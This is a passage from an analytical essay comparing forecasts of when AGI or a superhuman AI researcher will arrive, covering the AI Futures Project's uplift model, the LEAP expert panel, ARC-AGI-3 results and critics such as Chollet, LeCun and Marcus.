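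The forecasters then adjusted the model's dates by judgement. Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because unreliable reasoning and poor alignment might hold back AI coding even after its technical skill was good enough. The final medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's August forecast also left a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070, or never.

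All these dates are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters adopted this condition after they realised in August that some of them had been making no allowance for deliberate slowdowns, although their published notes implied that they all did.

### The uplift calculation

A simplified version of the uplift method fits on one line. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. The time until the automated coder is then:

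months = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The excess over 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, these estimates imply that the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

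| Uplift now | Doubling time | Target | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 | Early 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The target matters least. The forecasters reduced it from the full model's median of 32x to 20x because a company can let AI do coding tasks less efficiently than people would. Using 32x would add only about three and a half months.

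The estimated date is most sensitive to the doubling time, because it multiplies everything else. If the true doubling time is 10% longer, the wait grows by the same proportion, or about two months. A 10% error in today's excess changes the date by less than one month.

The doubling time comes mostly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, seven months apart. The first, for a model released in September 2025, gave a median uplift of 1.25x among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. The second, for a model first used internally in February 2026, gave an average of 4x. Taken at face value, the excess over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The newer model was unusually good for its date, and correcting for that gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened this to 5 months, partly in deference to two researchers who felt that uplift was growing more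 slowly. The surveys also used different kinds of average, and their respondents may not have been comparable. Exaggeration by staff would not affect the doubling time if it was proportionally the same in both surveys, but would make it too short if staff exaggerated more about the newer model.

The date is less sensitive to today's uplift, but estimates of that uplift vary so widely that they can move the date even further. A METR study found speedups of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, and Anthropic's staff reported 4x. With the other inputs unchanged, 4x gives September 2027, while 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives the spring of 2030. The calculation shows that the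 argument for an early date doesn't depend on any extreme assumption, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 2027 from 2030.

### The November update

In November, after three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) Speeding up progress this much takes more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, and faster work by employees doesn't increase the supply of chips.

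The forecasters then kept only the model runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the runs that met both conditions had slower growth.

They compared this with several simpler methods.

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
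|---|---|
| Straight-line projection of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of the extra uplift from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | 2027, if AI can keep accelerating without more chips |
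| AI Futures Model, runs with 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple projections don't allow for AI speeding up its own development further, so their dates could well be too late. But they also share a good deal of evidence, much of it from inside one company. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

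The filtered result depends on a small share of the model's runs. In Kokotajlo's version, the most bullish of the three, fewer than 4% of runs had reached 1.7x by November, and the filter discarded the rest. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and the world is on one of its faster paths. But an outcome that was so unlikely under the model may also mean that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining runs may match the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error and reached no strong conclusion.

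METR was also very uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. If AI's share is still 80%, AI alone accounts for a speedup of between 1.2x and 2.4x. The low end is no more than the figure the forecasters used for May, and filtering on it would presumably have kept many more runs with later dates. "Likely in 2027" is a reasonable conclusion from the middle of METR's range, but it is much less secure across the whole range.

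### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

Patel reaches a similar conclusion without a quantitative model. He argues from how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from high-school competitions. In the autumn of 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects AI to improve at AI research in the same way.

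The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI systems are starting to automate proof, but there is "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. Proving a conjecture is only part of mathematics. Someone first has to see that the conjecture is worth making, and inventing topology or group theory was a greater achievement than solving most of the problems within them.

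Patel accepts that AI's progress has been lopsided. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do any of the things on Ord's list, so those abilities were evidently less necessary than people thought. His more important point is that AI research has different aims from mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, and often value a solved problem for the theory it leads to. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they will use one that does even if nobody can explain why. Working through a long list of conjectures would do little for mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable.

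His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, a technique for passing information across long sequences. Patel thinks AI is especially good at finding such overlooked combinations, because it is persistent and has knowledge of many neighbouring fields.

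Patel's reply is convincing about what companies need, and it weakens Ord's objection considerably. It is less convincing about what research involves in practice. The famous problems that AI has solved had exact statements, often written by mathematicians decades earlier, and answers that a computer could check. An AI researcher has a clear goal, which is to build a better model, but no similar list of problems to solve. The researcher could try countless changes, but each experiment uses scarce chips, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Deciding which experiments to run is a practical form of asking good questions, so Ord's objection still applies as a question about research taste.

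Here the evidence increasingly supports Patel. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Anthropic's Opus 5 was on a par with human experts in research taste. But the test used tasks with verifiable results, which are the most similar to mathematics. When Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, where people had to judge the quality, the models still chose experiments poorly and misinterpreted their findings.

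### How much weight to give 2027

Zvi Mowshowitz has followed these forecasts closely and agrees with their direction, but he doesn't go as far as the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks it is a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, but he also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat it as the baseline.

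His main reason is that small differences in how quickly an exponential trend accelerates produce large differences in the date, and past observations are noisy. The uplift calculation supports this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists other ways the early date could be wrong. METR's estimates could be wrong, research could run into a bottleneck, or the companies could stop. He is also puzzled that METR's report changed so many minds, since it was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already published about their own work. He argues that people who took those accounts seriously should have moved their dates months earlier.

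His caution seems right. The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is good enough to make 2027 a serious possibility, but the claim that 2027 is more likely than not depends on one uncertain measurement and on a model that did not predict that measurement. People who have studied the question closely disagree less than the headlines suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a conversation from late November between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil put it at about 20%, and the two agreed that either figure was high enough to need a plan.

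## The view that general AI is decades away

Ege Erdil, whose median is 2040, is the more cautious forecaster in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, but most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of more than 300 AI experts, give even later dates. The 2050 date in the first section comes from this panel. On average, its experts give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture has. But the median expert expects AI to take much longer to outperform good professionals in every kind of mental work.

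### Who answers, and how

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Only 20 of them, or 6%, work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so few are likely to have seen a leading company's unreleased work. The same surveys go to 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the American public. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

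In each survey, or wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asks for numerical forecasts and written reasons. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked how likely AGI was before 2100 and, if AGI did come by then, when. It used the 90th-percentile definition described earlier. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the superforecasters' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

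The typical expert gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That range measures the typical expert's own uncertainty, not the disagreement among experts, which could be much wider.

### A forecast of a vote

The panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, rather than when it would exist.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much this can matter, using a question from the first wave about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The panelist expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and to mistake slower progress for it 20% of the time. The chance that the panel will call progress rapid is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

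The actual question was even more confusing, because it asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid", which is a prediction of a vote share, not a probability. The average answer was 23%, and the white paper at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question the same way. The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another critic, Yarrow Bouchard, complained.

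The AGI question asks for a probability, so it avoids the worse of these problems. But the panel may still take time to agree. A forecaster who expects a qualifying system in 2046, and thinks the panel will argue for four years about whether it beats good professionals in every occupation, should answer 2050. The panel could also be too lenient and vote early, as some academics already say that AGI exists. Either effect could plausibly move the date by a few years, but neither could lead a forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 to answer 2050.

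Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organisers, defended this kind of question to titotal on two grounds. Researchers can check a prediction about a vote, whereas in 2030 people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. The wording also gets useful information from a panelist who will always say that progress is rapid, because he can still predict what his peers will say. titotal accepts that some questions should be checkable, but would also ask people directly what they believe. That would be especially useful for AGI, because the panel is due to run only until 2028 and its median member expects the vote around the middle of the century, when the panel will probably no longer exist.

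### Where the extra decades come from

In the eighth wave, the median expert also gave AI an even chance of reaching, by 2030, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups therefore expect about two decades between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that passes the test for AGI.

Part of that gap comes from the word "every" in the definition. Suppose that AI has a 99% chance of passing in each of 100 occupations by some year. If the occupations were independent, AI would have only a 37% chance of passing in all of them. They are not independent, since one model may do many jobs and better judgement would help it in most of them. But the calculation shows why someone can expect AI to take over nearly all office work fairly soon and still give a late date for AGI.

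Reliability is a more direct reason to doubt the technology. An accountant who got one return in five wrong would not be among the best 10% of the profession, so an 80% success rate on a day's work is far below the panel's standard. The models also did poorly on Epoch AI's own staff work, which suggests that the gap is real. Cost seems a weaker reason to expect a long delay. If the first capable system costs 20 times as much as a human and its price halves every year, it would reach the limit of five times a human's cost in only two years.

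Laws could also delay AGI as the panel defines it, because the definition counts only commercially available systems. A system that could do every office job would not count if the company that built it used it only for its own research. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that AI was already dangerous enough for such restrictions. Others expected governments to regulate how people use AI rather than whether companies may release it.

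There are physical limits too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. That growth of about 17% a year fits steady improvement better than an explosion in AI research. However, the figure includes data centres used for other purposes, and AI could take a growing share of them.

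The final argument is from precedent. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, and no technology has ever replaced people in every kind of mental work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, many panelists also reasoned from precedent when asked how AI would affect life satisfaction around the world. They pointed out that the trend had hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic.

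Precedent is a sensible starting point, but it should count for less as direct evidence builds up. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* reports that in 2022 one group of superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070. The current panel's superforecasters give it a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions and the people differ, so the comparison is rough, but superforecasters appear to have become much less sceptical.

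These reasons easily explain a delay of several years between AI that can do a day's programming and AGI, but a delay of two decades is harder to explain. Legal limits and one or two occupations that are hard to automate might cause one that long, but in that case AI would already have transformed most office work, which is not what people usually have in mind when they hear that AGI is decades away. Otherwise, the forecast is right only if AI's general ability improves rather slowly after 2030. The panel disagrees on this point with the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect automated researchers to remove the remaining obstacles quickly.

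### Other surveys, and a comparison

The published researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in October 2023 gave an even chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2047. The panel's date is about ten years later, at about 2057, when it is adjusted to remove the assumption that AGI comes this century, which the researchers' date doesn't depend on. This gap is surprising because the researchers' definition appears harder to meet, since it includes physical work, and because they answered two and a half years before the panel, when AI was much weaker. Differences in who answered and in how each survey combined the answers must explain some of the gap. The panel's definition also mentions occupations, and in the AI Impacts survey, asking about occupations prompted much later dates than asking about tasks.

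AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published researchers again in December 2024. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. The researchers may well be wrong about AGI too, though not necessarily by as much.

Metaculus, where anyone can make a forecast, has a much earlier median of 2033, based on nearly 2,000 forecasts. According to 80,000 Hours, the site's users appear to be unusually interested in AI, which may help explain the early date.

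| Group | What the forecast is for | Date asked | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users | Four-part test, including robotics | February 2026 | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
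| LEAP experts | As above | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100; about 2057 otherwise |
| Published AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | October 2023 | 2116 |

The top row is for a much narrower milestone than the others, so the gap between 2027 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which is a fairer comparison with the panel's forecast. Their milestone requires greater ability than the panel's. The AI Futures forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows development and don't require a commercial release, but these differences are unlikely to account for 20 years, so most of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance.

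### How far the dates have moved

The panel has published only one set of AGI dates, so the closest evidence of how its timelines have changed is a question about AI's importance in 2040, which it answered in the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave. Answers are on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

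This is a modest shift for a year in which AI improved so much. By contrast, 80,000 Hours notes that the dates by which Metaculus gives general AI a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving both moved two years later in the year to February 2026, although in 2020 the median had been 50 years away. Forecasters who follow AI closely moved their dates later in 2025, as did the AI Futures Project, while the broader panel slowly came to expect more from AI.

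The panel's next two waves, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and from 16 June to 7 July, include no new date for AGI, so the panel's answers from the spring are the latest available.

### Objections to the panel

Some critics think the panel's questions lead people to expect too much. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard objected that even the "slow" scenario for 2030 included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and he put the chance of everything in it happening at well under one in a thousand. Respondents had no slower option. One of the white paper's authors replied that respondents only had to choose the closest scenario, so those expecting slower progress could still pick the slow one, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Progress in mathematics has since supported those panelists on at least one point. In the slow scenario,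 AI in 2030 rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but it already does so regularly in mathematics. Bouchard's objection applies to the scenarios, not to the AGI question.

The choice of panelists could matter more, since policy researchers are the largest group and employees of leading AI companies are a small minority. But in the first three waves, different kinds of experts gave significantly different answers in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), and chance alone would produce about 5%. So adding more industry members like the current ones would probably not change the median much.

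Panelists may also spend little time on each answer. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his own forecasts there as "rushed". Panelists wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the first three waves, which had 18 questions. If about as many people took part in each wave as in the second, that is about 70 words per person per question, which is enough for a sensible paragraph but not for a careful forecast of the next 75 years. Readers who see only the headline numbers get even less of this reasoning. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the published summary of the fifth wave gave a very different impression from the full report.

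The most serious problem is that the panel answered before the autumn of 2026, so it had not seen AI solve a Millennium Prize problem, or METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. The panel had also underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks by then. How far its dates should move depends on why the panelists chose late ones. Those who mainly doubted that AI would become so good at technical work should now give much earlier dates. Those who always expected this, but thought that psychotherapy, courtroom advocacy or government approval would hold AI up until the 2040s, have much less reason to change their dates because of a mathematical proof.

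## The view that language models cannot get there without new ideas

The AI Futures Project and the expert panel disagree about how fast AI will improve. Some prominent researchers think the speed doesn't matter, because language models lack an ability that general intelligence needs and more chips, data and training of the usual kind won't supply it. If they are right, rising benchmark scores can't show when AGI will arrive, because they track only the abilities that are improving. For instance, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories, so extrapolating from those two scores would never predict any progress on that ability.

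Many AI researchers held some version of this view in early 2025. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 responses, mostly from academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Their answers don't show when they expected AGI, and the survey did not specify what counted as "current approaches". The 76% includes both people who thought bigger models alone would not be enough and people who thought the whole line of research was mistaken, which is a much bolder claim. The first group may well have been right, because developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, reasoning and agent software.

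### Learning an unfamiliar skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough practice data. He focuses instead on how efficiently a system learns something new. The foundation accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet argued that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

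His ARC-AGI tests are meant to show the gap. In the first two versions, each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some change, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People can do this without training. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Large companies' models reached 40–50% by December 2025, but Chollet was unimpressed. In a Fast Company interview quoted by funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he described OpenAI's approach as "preemptive brute forcing". He said he believed the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on training for this one test, using extra puzzles generated from the public samples.

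The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, should be harder to prepare for. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, infer the goal, learn the rules and plan. Human testers could solve all of them. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. By September, a model had almost completely solved the benchmark.

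| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The recent scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns differ in what the model can keep between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the second, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses older material when the conversation gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for the second setup in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The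 Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that only a shared setup allows a fair comparison between companies. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two figures come from different columns. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the site's own coverage and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison.

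That is still an enormous jump, and Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions for each level among those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its memory features on, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, but they stayed ahead for less than six months. People are still far cheaper. Astra's run at its highest reasoning setting cost $17,332, enough to pay human testers for about 1,350 attempts at a game, before bonuses.

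It is unclear whether these scores show the general learning ability that Chollet said was missing. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, as he predicted they would. Doing well on one kind of new problem also doesn't seem to prepare a model for another. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small gets 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the games. On the other hand, the games in the scored set were new to the models, and the largest companies are no longer the only ones with systems that can play them well. For *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) built agents on a freely available Chinese language model and ran them on a single graphics card without internet access. Each agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The best submission scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard,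 although nobody had trained the model's weights on the test games.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and said when it launched the games that solving them would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. But Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet finds progress twice as fast as he had predicted and has moved his AGI forecast earlier. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and targets what its organisers call the "invention gap", tasks that require coming up with a new idea rather than applying a known one. A year ago the foundation was still asking whether AI could pick up an unfamiliar rule as easily as an ordinary person. Inventing something is much harder, and many people would struggle to do it.

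### Predicting the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, thinks other companies train their models to predict the wrong thing. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts the results of an action, so that the system can compare several actions before taking one. He would train the world model mainly on video, audio and sensor readings. It can't predict every pixel of a video, because details such as where each splinter of a breaking glass will land are unpredictable, so LeCun wants it to predict a more abstract representation that leaves them out. If a glass were sliding off a table, the model would predict that it will fall and probably break.

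LeCun remains harshly critical of the language-model approach. Brown University (2026) reports an April lecture in which he said the industry was investing hundreds of billions on the assumption that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and called that "complete BS". At the RAISE Summit in Paris, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he said language models were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or industrial sensor data. His evidence was that nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that can do the housework.

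Those machines are the right test of LeCun's claim, and they still don't exist. But in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says current systems also lack consistent memory, planning and reasoning, and the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against that. In one game, Astra's notes recorded the position of a rotating hub, the lengths of several moving parts and the exact sequence of changes it intended to make. In a separate trial that let it run code, it played a maze game with guards. It wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and for the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Astra, a language model, was planning with a world model that nobody had built into it.

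LeCun could fairly answer that a small game with fixed rules is very different from a kitchen. His objection therefore still applies to noisy physical settings, and it is a good reason to expect a later date for any milestone that includes physical work. The expert panel's definition of AGI doesn't include physical work, so AGI in that sense could in principle arrive before robots can load a dishwasher.

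### Learning on the job

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, however many jobs it does, whereas a new employee is often slow in the first week and valuable after six months. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and gave this lack of continual learning as one of his main reasons. The obvious test is to give a system the same job for several months and see whether its work improves.

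Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a more radical objection. He told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. Supporters of ever-larger models often cite Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton himself counts language models among the methods that rely on human knowledge, because they start from human writing, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

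Developers have already moved some way towards Sutton's position by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which lets a model learn from the results of its own actions. But this training mostly stops at release, and after that the model depends on its context window and its notes.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show how much notes and preserved reasoning can help a model. Under the standard setup, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. With its earlier reasoning preserved, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, which ARC Prize labels "none". In these games, preserving earlier reasoning raised the score more than allowing more reasoning did, and ordinary software could supply the memory. The winning paper in this year's ARC Prize, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, extended this idea by giving a model a complete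 record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

This evidence is limited because the games are short. ARC Prize's human testers got through about nine in 90 minutes, and notes that are good enough for a ten-minute game may not be good enough for a job. Notes can easily record that a client hates footnotes, but it is less clear that they can capture a skill learned through practice, such as a film editor's sense of when a scene has gone on too long. A company could retrain a model on records of its past work, but current methods need far more examples than a person does, and few jobs produce that many.

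Patel accepts most of this criticism, although he predicts an early date for superintelligence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that today's models are worse than humans at almost everything and that their missing learning abilities limit how useful they are. He points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't work as his video editor. He also lists mastering an unfamiliar video game quickly as one of the main things that still separate people from AI. Astra's results suggest that this is out of date for small puzzle games, though a commercial video game is far larger and takes many hours to master. The claim about continual learning has held up better than any other in this debate, because nobody has yet shown a model improving at an ordinary job over months as a person does.

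### Reasoning outside the training data

Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. He favors neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with the explicit symbols and rules of a conventional computer program. A good test of his claim is a problem whose answer cannot have been in the training data, such as one that nobody has solved.

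According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and others have independently verified it. If so, AI has passed that test with a result no model could have memorised, which is strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read.

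Results in mathematics are weak evidence on Marcus's point about reliability, because a proof checker can discard a thousand failed attempts and keep the one that works. Someone who uses a model for their taxes gets its first attempt and may not notice a mistake, so a model can be excellent at proofs and still do taxes badly. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the robustness of its abilities is "THE key question". He expects it to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work fit that expectation well.

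Marcus also finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays. He is half right. Explicit symbols evidently help, and when Astra writes and runs a program, a neural network is working with a conventional symbolic system, much as he recommended. But he and others had argued that the field needed to change direction to do this, whereas Astra invented its shorthand as it played, and nobody had to design a symbolic component for each game. Marcus rightly adds that outsiders know little about how the model works inside, so it is hard to say how far OpenAI departed from its usual methods.

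### How new the ideas have to be

Even if language models need new ideas, as the critics argue, the critics' conclusion does not necessarily follow. Language models probably needed new ideas to get from ChatGPT to the agents of 2026, and researchers supplied them: training on verifiable problems, long chains of thought, and software that manages a model's memory. The benchmark trends of the past few years already include the effects of these inventions. Anyone who extends these trends assumes that useful ideas will keep coming at about the usual rate, which is a weaker assumption than that no more are needed. Patel goes further and expects AI to find the missing ideas itself.

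The critics' best answer is that the remaining ideas may be harder than the earlier ones. Researchers have known for decades that networks tend to lose old skills when trained on new ones, and having a model keep notes avoids that problem without solving it. However, fewer sceptics now base their case on a hard limit. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, says that responsible sceptics no longer confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall". They argue that progress will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect.

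Few of the critics' arguments include a date for AGI. Karpathy's ten-year estimate, counted from October 2025, points to the mid-2030s. Chollet said in 2025 that AGI was about five years away, and has since moved his forecast to an earlier date. The arguments of LeCun, Sutton and Marcus don't imply a particular year.

Even so, a forecaster can put a probability on an invention without knowing what it will be. An idea with a 5% chance of turning up each year has about a 50% chance of turning up within 14 years. Suppose a forecaster would give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if present methods were sufficient, but thinks there is a 30% chance that they are not. The forecast should then drop to 35%, plus a little for the chance that someone finds the missing idea by 2030.

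## The view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who argue that AGI is not a milestone, think it matters less than most forecasters assume when the next big idea arrives. A new method changes the economy only after companies have built products with it, people have learned to use them and organisations have rearranged their work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and compare AI with them. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, put AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

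### Four stages and their speed limits

The framework adapts an older theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate each stage with an example from software.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Making a product reliable, and learning what nobody has written down |
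| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Changing habits, and finding out where the product fails |
| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Changing organisations, professional norms and laws |

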